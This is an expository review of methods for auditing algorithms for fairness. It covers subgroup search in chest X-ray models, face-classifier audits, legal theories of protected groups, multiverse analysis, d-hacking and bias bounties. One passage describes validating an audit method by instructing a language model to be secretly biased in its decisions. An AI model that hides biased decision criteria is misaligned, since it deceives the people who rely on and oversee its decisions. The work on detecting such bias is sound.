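Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the data rule out a disparity larger than the tolerance, so a group does not get a certificate merely because its sample is too small to reveal a disparity. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also recommends confidence intervals, but cautions that extremely small subgroups remain hard to assess.

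Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give three reasons an audit may report no disparity: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong characteristics, or the group is too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in each case. When they tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, the size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

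The same simulations included a check for whether a disparity arose through proxies. It gave the right answer in all 144 cases when the researchers supplied the correct columns. When they supplied the wrong ones, it gave no warning and missed all 48 disparities that the model had caused.

Audits of error rates have even less data, because each rate is calculated from only some members of a group. In a group of 100 patients of whom 10 are ill, the false negative rate depends only on those 10. If that rate is near 50%, a gap must be about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant in a single test.

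An auditor could make a clean result more informative by reporting, for each group, the smallest gap that the test would probably have detected. This figure is needed for fixed lists too, since a single planned test on a group of 100 misses a true gap of 10 points about half the time. A search of 1,000 groups with the Bonferroni correction misses a true gap of 20 points in a group of that size just as often.

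## Whether the groups found are ones that matter

A disparity can hold up on new data and still be of little use to an auditor. ALD's top result on the American census data was married men, which reflected a real gap in income but not unfair treatment by any system. Other searches return groups that nobody can describe, that no law protects, or that are just the people who received a particular decision.

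### A search through 223,228 chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for groups in a collection of X-rays with unusually full patient records, so they could check afterwards what they had found. They trained a model on 178,684 images to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used another 22,263 images to form the groups and the remaining 22,281 to measure how well the model worked in each group. The model classified 87% of those remaining images correctly, but only because most of them showed no enlarged heart. Its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected, was 47%. Its specificity, the share of images without an enlarged heart that it correctly cleared, was 94%.

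The search used a simplified version of DOMINO, a clustering method from 2022. CLIP, a separate program trained on ordinary pictures and text, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. DOMINO then sorts the X-rays into a set number of groups, here 15, so that the images in each group look alike and receive similar scores from the heart model. The sorting needs neither demographic data nor the true diagnoses.

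The auditor sets a weight, γ, that determines how much the scores count. DOMINO raises the probability of each score to the power γ. If an image's score is twice as likely in one group as in another, a γ of 10 multiplies the odds of the first group over the second by 2^10, or 1,024. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used that value in an earlier study of the same X-rays, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*.

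For comparison, the 2026 study also measured 17 groups drawn from the records, such as women, Black patients, people over 60 and images taken from the side.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 | 8 |
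| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from the rest | 7 | 6 |

(The abstract gives the highest accuracy among the discovered groups as 0.90, but the text and the detailed results both give 0.92. For the recorded groups, the text gives 0.94 and the detailed results 0.95.)

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the search exposes larger gaps than the usual analysis. They compared each discovered group's records with everyone else's to see what its members had in common. Group membership was most strongly linked to how the hospital had taken the image. Groups rarely mixed front and side views, or front views taken with the beam passing through the chest in opposite directions. Tubes and other support devices also marked out several groups. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and "Pacific Islander" was the only ethnicity with a significant link to any of them. Some groups remained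 unexplained. Two had similar records but differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

A group defined by image view can matter a great deal to patients. One of the two front views magnifies the heart, and a hospital that knows its software does worse on that view can order another image. But the search did not return Black patients as a group, although the recorded data show a disparity for them. The model detected 60% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall, and correctly cleared 89% of their other images, compared with 94% overall. An auditor who ran only the search would have missed this disparity. Bissoto and colleagues recommend using the search in addition to checking the usual groups.

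### A group made of positive results

The lowest accuracy in the study, 0.61, is for group A5, which the study describes as "Positive preds". Sensitivity for this group is 0.98 and specificity is 0.02, so the model called nearly every image in it positive.

Any group made up only of images that a model called positive will have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and its accuracy will be the share of those positive results that were correct. If 61 of 100 such images show an enlarged heart, the model has detected all 61 and cleared none of the other 39, so its accuracy is 61%.

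Bissoto and colleagues describe the model's confidence in A5 as inflated. Their figures for the whole test set imply that roughly 60% of the model's positive results were correct, so the positive results in A5 were about as reliable as the rest. Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92. That spread of 16 points is only slightly wider than the 15 points among the recorded groups.

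The study argues that differences in how common the disease is cannot explain the gaps, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on it. That is correct, but they do depend on whether the search has sorted people by the model's answer. So does the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. The AUROC was 0.67 in A5 and 0.86 overall. A group of high-scoring images leaves out the healthy patients with the lowest scores, which lowers the AUROC even if the model works equally well for everyone.

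The problem recurs when the search changes. Bissoto and colleagues repeated it with a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, and the worst group again consisted of positive results, with the same accuracy of 0.61. Several other groups did change, and four of the 15 were now linked to lung disease, where previously none had been. In the 2025 study, a search of skin images found a group with an accuracy of 5%. Of its 738 images, 721 were benign, so the model must have called almost all of them malignant.

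An auditor could avoid this by comparing positive results only with other positive results and checking whether they are wrong more often for some patients. The second-worst X-ray group, A10, looks more informative because it contained both positive and negative results. Many of its images showed pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on A10, and the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test used only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

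The search did better in a trial where the researchers knew which groups it should find. They added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to some of the X-rays, and DOMINO separated all four combinations without any information about the marks.

### Whether people can tell what a group is

A clustering method returns groups of images, and a person has to say what the images in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object-detection model did badly. Some groups came from DOMINO, some from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. Each student described 12 groups, using phrases such as "broccoli on pizza".

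The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and found enough for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

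Only DOMINO was significantly better than the random mistakes. Three students saw each group. For groups found by the two algorithms, all three students gave the same description only 25% of the time.

A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images on display were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for errors. Even if a model recognises stop signs in snow as well as anywhere else, an algorithm can collect the 20 snowy photographs on which the model failed, and the viewer will conclude that snow is the problem.

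The X-ray study appears to contain an example. Group A0 had a sensitivity of 0.10, and its members were more often male and heavy than other patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But among the study's recorded groups, sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.47 for severely obese patients, about the same as for everyone. Bissoto and colleagues give no figure for heavy men as a group, and the margin of error for A0 implies that only about 35 of its images showed an enlarged heart. They make the same suggestion for a group of older patients from the second search, whose sensitivity was 0.17, but sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 0.45.

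Later work supports checking a group's description against everyone it fits. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats the warning that models which fail on a discovered group often do not fail on the complete group, and presents a tool that gathers all the examples matching a description. Groups defined by rules are easier to read than clusters. In a study reported in *Divisi* (2025), all 13 participants could quickly tell from a table of rules which airline customers were dissatisfied. Three had used clustering in their own work and found it cumbersome, because they had to open each cluster and work out what it contained. However, Johnson and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a description is accurate because it is easy to read.

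### Combining demographics with lighting and image quality

One way to get readable groups from images is to define them in advance by both the person and the picture. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, do this for software that classifies faces as male or female. They measure accuracy for each demographic group, then for each visual condition, such as dim light, blur or glasses, and then for combinations like race, age, lighting and image quality together. Finally, they rank the combinations that have enough images. These are the results for one of their two models:

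| Data set | Overall accuracy | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright light) | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |

The paper does not name the worst combinations, so a reader cannot tell for whom the software is least accurate. It also leaves out their sizes, but the figure for UTKFace, 65.91%, is what 29 correct answers out of 44 would give. If the group did have 44 images and the software were equally accurate for everyone, a result that bad would occur less than once in a million tries, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even if the audit examined a thousand groups. But the worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is, and Aslam and colleagues did not measure the gap again on new images.

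They conclude that an audit by demographics alone can hide these failures. That is plausible, but their tables do not give the accuracy for the worst demographic group, which is needed to show it. On CelebA, the worst combination had higher accuracy than blurred images as a whole. The accuracy for blurred images is an average over subsets of those images, so some subsets must have scored below 91.4%. Either blur was not among the combined conditions or the minimum size removed the worst cases.

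Aslam and colleagues also retrained the models in six ways and repeated the audit. Several methods helped on some data sets, but none helped consistently. One raised the worst accuracy on UTKFace from 65.9% to 74.2%, and another lowered it on CelebA.

CIFA's groups are easier to act on than clusters, because a company that knew its software failed on older women in dim light could collect more photographs of them in that light. However, CIFA can find such a group only if someone has already thought to consider lighting.

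### Letting a language model propose the attributes

A language model can draw up a longer list than most auditors would. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use one to audit other language models that make decisions about people. Their method works like this:

1. Sort the applications into 10 clusters and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model and ask which attributes might affect a decision. It does not see any decisions.
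3. For each attribute, have a language model write two versions of every application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
4. Discard attributes whose two versions differ in other ways too. A second model judges this, and it removed 42% of the candidates.
5. Submit both versions to the audited model and test whether the changes in its decisions favour one side.

The test counts only applications whose outcome changed. Suppose the auditor varies the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. The audited model approves 220 of them only with a minority religion and 130 only with the majority religion, and treats the rest alike. McNemar's test gives

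(220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1

which is far above the usual threshold of 3.84. Arcuschin and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested. They also stop early when the result is already clear or when an attribute has almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the cost.

An audit of seven models from 2025 covered hiring, loans and university admissions. Its search found biases by sex and race, which earlier researchers had already chosen to test for, and some biases that they had not. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points, although the job description did not mention languages. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, and two favoured a formal writing style. Every bias by sex favoured women, and every bias by race favoured minority applicants. Most effects were between 2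 and 6 points.

The two versions of each application are meant to differ in only one respect, so a change in the decision is better evidence of cause than a gap between existing groups. In a validation test, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to be secretly biased, and the method caught 85% of these biases. Some of the main results are less secure, because a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is hard to reconcile with a corrected significance test unless the intervals ignore the pairing. The rewritten applications can also be odd. For example, one described a "Miguel Garcia" who belonged to a Hindu organisation.

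The method also discards any attribute that often appears as a reason in the audited model's written reasoning, because it is designed to find influences missing from that reasoning. A fairness audit should keep these openly stated biases in its results. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had no reported bias in university admissions, even though its written reasoning openly counted an applicant's background in their favour.

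Clustering and language models differ mainly in what they can miss. A language model proposes named attributes, so the auditor immediately knows what a result means. But it can propose only attributes it can generate from 30 applications, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that no others are tested. The test also varies one attribute at a time. In the two-by-two table of race and gender, changing everyone's race would help one gender and harm the other equally, so the test would find nothing. Clustering can find a pattern that nobody has thought of, but someone then has to explain it.

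*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Apple for image models, combines the two approaches. A language model suggests both difficulties that the tool searches for directly and attributes that it uses to cluster the data.

Arcuschin and colleagues treat each result as a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination. The experiment cannot show, for example, whether preferring a formal writing style is harmless or penalises people with less schooling.

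### The case for protecting groups that no law names

If a discovered group overlaps heavily with a protected one, existing law may already apply. In the Dutch student-grant case, for example, official statistics linked the worst-treated cluster to migration background. The dispute is over whether groups with no such link matter.

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Wachter (2022) divides algorithmic groups into two kinds. Some are easy to understand but unprotected, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. Others have no everyday meaning, such as people who move a mouse in a certain way. Wachter's examples of decisions based on such traits include Dutch insurers charging more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders looking at how fast applicants scroll through a website.

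Wachter concedes that these groups do not fit current law, since most have no stigma or history of oppression and many exist only briefly. The argument for protecting them rests on the law's purpose. On Wachter's reading, legal scholars broadly agree that discrimination law should secure people's access to goods such as work, credit, housing and education, so that they can plan their lives. Someone who knows that a university wants good grades can study, but someone refused a loan for scrolling too fast can do nothing, because they do not know the rule, would not guess it, and may face a different one next month. For that person the trait is as fixed as age or race, which Wachter calls artificial immutability.

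The strength of this argument is its focus on the harm to the person refused. Being refused a home loan does the same harm whether or not the group has a name. The argument also explains why publishing the rule is not enough, since people may be unable to change the trait.

Wachter's proposal fits awkwardly with audits that compare groups, however. If people deserve protection from criteria they cannot know or control, the wrong lies in using the criterion, and an auditor could object to it without comparing any groups. The proposal would then require auditors to review which characteristics a system uses more than to search for disparities.

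### The case for socially salient groups

Many philosophers and lawyers argue that discrimination concerns groups that society already recognises. According to Wachter's survey, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if perceived membership affects how people treat one another across many areas of life. *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (Foran, 2022) makes salience a necessary condition, arguing that the law should recognise a characteristic as a ground of discrimination only if it is generally morally irrelevant and people widely regard others as unequal because of it.

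One good reason for this restriction is that disadvantage accumulates for salient groups. A woman whom one employer rejects for her sex may meet the same attitude from other employers, banks and landlords, whereas a dog owner who pays more for one insurance policy can usually go elsewhere. The other is that without some restriction, the term "disadvantaged group" would mean very little, because every decision rule treats somebody worse and a search can always find a description of the people the rule rejects. Kearns and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they ruled out groups defined as "everyone the system got wrong".

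Not everyone accepts the restriction. Wachter reports that the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson would count hiring by eye colour as discrimination but leaves open whether it is always wrong. American law already protects one group that is hardly salient, by barring health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information.

Whether disadvantage accumulates also depends on whether companies buy the same software. If most lenders in a country used the same score, the fast scrollers would be refused by most of them, and their disadvantage could last as long as the score was in use. To find out whether any algorithmic group is in that position, an auditor would have to follow the same people across several companies.

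Whether an error is worth fixing does not depend on which side is right. A hospital should want to know that its software fails on X-rays taken from the side, even if nobody would call those patients a social group. The dispute matters more in lending or hiring, where companies may lawfully turn people away and a rejected applicant needs a legal ground to object.

### Which combinations count

The same problem arises within the protected attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups that a European audit might have to cover. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give

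2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592

before anyone adds age. Some of these combinations have a documented history of their own. The paper mentions Hungarian Roma in the housing market and French people of Maghrebi origin in the labour market. Most of the 2,592 have none that an auditor could cite.

The European Court of Justice took a narrow view of combined grounds of discrimination in *Parris*. A man wanted his civil partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the couple had to have registered before he turned 60, when civil partnerships were not yet legal. He argued that the rule harmed him as an older gay man. As Wachter recounts, the court held that two grounds cannot combine into a new category when discrimination is not established on either ground alone. The judge in the General Motors case had reasoned in much the same way forty years earlier.

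Social salience is a less strict filter, because it would admit any combination that people recognise and treat badly, including Black women and older gay men. But it favours groups whose treatment somebody has already documented, and auditors run searches partly to find groups that nobody has documented yet.

Himmelreich and colleagues set out requirements that a fair test must meet for whichever groups it covers, but they do not say which groups are relevant. The first requirement, minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size can break this rule and can also discourage data collection. Suppose a system is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. Collecting enough records to raise its share to 2% doubles the weighted gap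 and could turn a pass into a fail.

They suggest testing whether every group gets good enough treatment instead of whether all groups get equal treatment. For a group of n people and a measured accuracy m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √( m(1 − m) / n )

An optimistic auditor fails the system only if the top of the range is below the required minimum. A pessimistic one passes it only if the bottom is above the minimum. If the worst group in CIFA did have 44 images, its range would be 54% to 78%, and with a minimum of 80% the software would fail either way. (The formula does not correct for testing many groups.)

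A minimum standard suits algorithmic groups because it does not require comparison with a better-treated group, which Wachter notes is often hard to find. It works less well for scarce goods. An employer with ten vacancies cannot give every group enough jobs, so an audit of selection rates still has to compare groups.

Setting a minimum detection rate would have changed the main finding for the X-ray model. If a hospital required the software to detect at least 80% of enlarged hearts, the software would fail in all 17 recorded groups, where the highest rate was 60%. Among the discovered groups, only A5 would pass, because it consists almost entirely of positive results.

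## Whether a search is harder to manipulate than a list, and who should run it

Von Zahn and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose the groups because an auditor who picks them by hand can leave out the awkward ones. But whoever sets up the algorithm still decides which columns it may use, which people to exclude, which metric to calculate, how small a group can be, what counts as significant, how to rank the results and how many to report.

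The studies described earlier show how much room these settings leave for manipulation, though nothing suggests that anyone misused them. In the Dutch student-grant audit, the researchers set aside 34,050 students, about 14% of the total. They tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and kept the size that separated the clusters best. An auditor who wanted a reassuring report could just as easily keep the size that separated them worst. In the COMPAS data, the choice of ranking determined whether African American defendants or the small category "Other" came higher on the list. The audited party may also control which data the auditor sees.

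The interview example illustrates how much these settings can hide. The software mainly disadvantaged women aged 55 and over. If the analyst leaves out the sex column, a search for badly treated age groups can find only the whole group aged 55 and over, whose selection rate still fails the four-fifths rule. To get a pass, the analyst would also have to raise the minimum group size to 300, forcing the search to merge that group with people aged 50 to 54. A careful reader would probably object to this minimum, because 300 people are 30% of the log, more than twice the share that 30,000 students made up in the Dutch audit. An auditor with a list could have made the age gap disappear by dividing people at age 40, which few readers would question.

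A large disparity is harder to hide from a search than from a list, as long as the right columns are in the data, but tampering with a search is harder to spot. A reader can ask why a group is missing from a list, but needs the search log to work out whom a minimum group size removed. The analyst can also try many settings in private. Three sets of columns, three metrics, five minimum sizes, two significance levels and two rankings already give 180 versions of the audit.

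### Running every reasonable version of an audit

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose running every version of the analysis and publishing all the results. The analyst lists every decision that could reasonably have gone another way and repeats the analysis for every combination of choices. They adapted this method, called multiverse analysis, from psychology, where researchers introduced it after many published findings had failed to replicate.

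Their case study used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and the task was to predict who had public health insurance. Nine decisions about building the model, such as whether to use race as an input and how to band ages, produced 61,440 models. Simson and colleagues then measured the fairness of each model by race in 28 ways, without changing the model or its predictions. The 28 ways came from three decisions:

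- whether to compare white people with everyone else, or to compare all nine racial groups separately and take the largest gap between any two
- whether to keep or leave out any racial groups that the analyst had dropped from the training data
- whether to use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens

The metric was a version of equalized odds that takes the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. Depending on how the researchers measured it, its value varied by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models and across the whole range for 5.80%.

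One model with a typical amount of variation had these scores on the full test data:

| Comparison | All groups kept | Two smallest groups left out |
|---|---|---|
| All racial groups separately | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| White people against everyone else | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two smallest groups made up only about 0.3% of the people, yet leaving them out halved the score. Merging everyone who was not white into one group removed nearly all of it. Across all 28 versions, the model scored between 0.02 and 1.00. (The paper's text gives its best score as 0, but the detailed results go no lower than 0.02.)

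Chance probably explains part of this spread. With nine groups, the score depends on the two most extreme ones, and a group with a handful of members can have an error rate of 0% or 100% by luck. The subsets make small groups even smaller. So an analyst could not necessarily hide a real disparity of 0.9, even though the score moved by that much. Still, a movement that large means readers can learn little from a single published score unless they know how the auditor grouped people.

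Multiverse analysis leaves the analyst to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative. Half of the 28 versions merged the racial groups, so an average over all of them would make most models look fairer than they are. A company could lower its average further by adding more versions that merge groups. It could also search the same grid for its most flattering score, which Simson and colleagues warn against. Readers therefore need every result, along with the settings that produced the extremes. Measuring one finished model in 28 ways takes little computing, so the effort involved is a weak excuse for withholding results.

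Simson and colleagues varied the groups on a list, but their method would also work for a search. An auditor could run ALD or HBAC under each combination of settings and report how often each group appears. For the Dutch audit, this would mean publishing the clusters for every minimum size the researchers tried. If a group appears under nearly every setting, the company can hardly attribute it to a convenient choice of settings. A group that appears only at the lowest minimum size may still be real, because higher minimums would exclude a small group.

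### Choosing the model instead of the groups

Even a perfect choice of groups does not prevent what *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. A company tries many models, or tests them on many samples, and picks the combination with the smallest disparity. This differs from fairness hacking, in which the auditor keeps the same model and changes the groups or the metric. New York's fixed list would not stop d-hacking, because the company can change the model or the sample while keeping the groups and metric the same. D-hacking can also happen innocently, when a developer looks for the least discriminatory model and trusts a result that was partly luck.

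Black and colleagues demonstrated this with mortgage records from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The last column of this table shows the split on which logistic regression did best.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
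|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two, but the fairest on the chosen division into groups. A company that preferred the model for other reasons could publish only the result for that division. Reporting only the best of many tests understates the disparity, which is the reverse of the winner's curse.

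The choice of place can have a similar effect. In another experiment, logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points in the county that contains Boston and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby.

An analyst can also manipulate a search that splits the log at random, by trying several splits and publishing one that shows no disparity. This works even if every other setting is beyond criticism. Suppose the confirming test detects a real disparity on 70% of the possible splits. An analyst who tries ten random splits then has a 97% chance of finding at least one on which the test misses it. The auditor can prevent this by announcing the random seed before running the search, or by reporting the results of many splits.

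Black and colleagues suggest that companies register their tests beforehand and record every analysis they run. They also support "discrimination stress-testing", in which a regulator applies the model to hypothetical people the company has never seen. Developers can fit their models even to secret test data if they use it often enough, so the regulator would have to replace the data regularly.

American courts expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance or to an odd choice of comparison. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a comparable standard. This seems right, since the company usually has data that the plaintiff lacks.

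### The case for asking outsiders

Searches and multiverse analyses can examine only what somebody has recorded, but people who use a system, or whom it judges, may notice things that are missing from the data. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After the release, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team had not thought of religious buildings, and a search of its test data for gaps by race and gender would not have found the problem.

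*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) says that experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and that some harms appear only when people use a system in ways its makers did not expect. The General Motors case fits this argument. Five Black women said that the company had treated Black women badly, so nobody had to search its records to discover it.

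Asking outsiders which groups to examine also protects against manipulation. A company can pressure the auditor it pays and lobby lawmakers, but it cannot easily stop thousands of customers from naming a group. If outsiders name a group before seeing any data, their suggestion is also a hypothesis that an auditor can check with an ordinary confirmatory test, without the heavy correction that a search requires.

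Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which users found a problem during ordinary use, and studied four closely. The best known began in September 2020, when a man posted a picture of himself and a darker-skinned colleague on Twitter. The site's software cropped the preview to show only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others then ran their own tests. One user placed Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, so a user switched the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After the complaints, it decided to rely less on automatic cropping.

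These experiments were sensible because they changed one thing at a time. They were weaker evidence about the software in general, because thousands of people were trying images and the striking failures were most likely to spread, just as statistically significant results are most likely to be published.

In a more controlled trial, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, asked people without technical training to audit Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is. The participants used a tool called IndieLabel, which helps users form a suspicion, collect evidence and report it. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the participants found the same problems that experts had already discovered and others that nobody had flagged before. This supports the claim that experts' ideas limit their audits, but it does not show how many of the users'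 suspicions would be wrong.

### How a bias bounty works

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. A bias bounty applies the idea to fairness. Twitter held an early one in 2021, which lasted a week and relied on human judges to read written entries. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a version that software could run continuously. (Kearns also worked on the combinations approach in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.)

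Suppose that a lender's model wrongly predicts repayment for 20% of applicants, and for 40% of the self-employed, who are a tenth of the total. The bounty would work like this:

1. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, here the self-employed, together with a new model for that group. The new model is wrong for only 20% of them.
2. The organiser tests the submission on data held back for this purpose. Its score is the group's share of the data times the reduction in its error rate, or 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The organiser accepts any score of at least three quarters of a chosen tolerance, ε. If ε is 0.02, the bar is 0.015, and the submission passes.
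3. The organiser adds the rule to the top of the lender's model. Self-employed applicants now go to the new model and everyone else goes to the old one, so the overall error rate falls from 20% to 18%.
4. A later submission may make things worse for a group that an earlier one helped. The organiser therefore compares the current model with every previous version on each accepted group. If a previous version was better by enough to pass the same test, the organiser sends that group back to it.
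5. The process repeats until nobody can find another improvement that passes.

The process has to end because, with high probability, each accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least ε/2, which is one percentage point here. A model that starts with an error rate of 20% can have at most 20 updates, and no model can have more than 2/ε. This also limits payments. If the organiser pays $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement, the total for that model cannot exceed $20,000, apart from sampling error.

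Requiring participants to supply a better model makes their job harder, but a working replacement proves that the original model was making avoidable mistakes. A high error rate alone does not prove this, because nobody may be able to reduce the errors on a group such as "blurred photographs". A rule that defines the group lets the organiser test the group on new people, which reveals whether a participant has just collected a few examples that the model happened to get wrong.

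### What a bounty would miss

The score multiplies the gain by the size of the group, so bounties, like the earlier test for every combination, give little weight to small groups. A group with 1% of the applicants can score at most 0.01, even if the new model makes no mistakes, and the organiser in the example would reject the submission. The protection in step 4 is also loose for small groups. It allows a group's error rate to rise above its previous best by up to ε divided by the group's share, which is 20 percentage points for the self-employed.

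Lowering ε would help small groups but requires far more data. To handle U submissions with a probability δ of any mistaken verdict, the proof asks for a number of held-back records of at least

65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With ε at 0.02 and δ at 5%, this comes to about 86 million people for a thousand submissions and 142 million for a million. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention a refinement that would divide these figures by about seven. The proof covers the worst case, so a real bounty might need far fewer people, but a lender with 50,000 records could not rely on the guarantee.

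A bounty of this kind also targets avoidable errors, which differ from disparities. If a model is wrong for 40% of one group and 10% of another, and nobody can improve either figure from the available data, participants have nothing to submit. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct for unrepresentative data or missing information. They add that if a group's error rate stays high despite the efforts of many participants, this suggests that somebody should collect better data about that group.

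A trial with 83 university students, working in 36 teams, shows the difference between reducing errors and finding unfairness. One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted updates to a census model and reduced its error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. But the first two updates were for "men" and "women", whose error rates had been 28.7% and 27.2%. Together they replaced the model for everybody and produced 11.0 of the 11.3 percentage points of improvement. The other 13, for groups such as estate agents and office clerks, contributed 0.3 points in total. Some of that may be luck, because the students could see how each attempt did on the held-back data.

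The trial offers some support for involving people. Teams that combined their own analysis of the data with automated methods did better than teams that used only automated methods. However, Globus-Harris and colleagues describe these findings as informal, and the teams' approaches were not a random sample.

Few organisations have tried bias bounties since. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) looked for existing examples and found five programmes and five research publications.

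### Who can get in

Most outsiders cannot test a system on the scale that an audit requires. Twitter's users could see the previews, but a rejected borrower cannot see how the lender treated anyone else. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial content moderation software, reports that where a company sells access to its software, the fees can make a systematic audit unaffordable for researchers and civil society groups. The European Union's Digital Services Act supports outside audits of large platforms, but the paper notes that it does not cover moderation services such as Perspective API.

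This objection is serious if outsiders have to do the testing, but much weaker if they only have to name the groups. A rejected borrower can say "I think they turn down people who have just changed jobs", and an auditor with the log can check. The bounty design requires more of participants than it needs to. Kucenko and colleagues argue that organisers should lower the technical requirements so that people who cannot code can take part. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface in which a participant marks some examples of mistakes, and the software tries to infer the group and train the replacement model.

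People can also get around the problem by sharing their own records. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes an evaluation system that collects people's real conversations with language models, along with what they wanted and whether they thought they got it. Communities can then examine these records to answer their own questions.

### Who takes part

Open invitations attract some groups more than others. Twitter's cropping software also raised suspicions about gender. In January 2019, a user noticed that a preview of two men and two women had cut off both women's heads and neither of the men's. Hardly anyone joined in, and the complaint had little effect. The complaint about race, 20 months later, drew thousands of people, though the people who started the two complaints had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues could not explain the difference.

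The publicity an accusation gets also has little to do with the strength of the evidence. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The accusation got a lot of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of scientific proof. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check that they were right, but the discovery got little publicity. The company did later lower the minimum score to 1.

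These cases can't show how often users succeed. Shen and colleagues started with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so they were unlikely to find a suspicion that nobody shared. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that researchers know little about who takes part in such audits or how they divide the work.

Unequal participation can leave an absent group worse off than before. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested their method by submitting 11 demographic groups in turn. In Oregon income data, the updates for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error rate for Native Americans and related groups, which the researchers had not yet submitted. The protection in step 4 covers only groups that somebody has already submitted. In New York employment data, submitting the groups in a different order changed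 the final error rate for Black residents by 6.5 points, although the overall error rate hardly changed.

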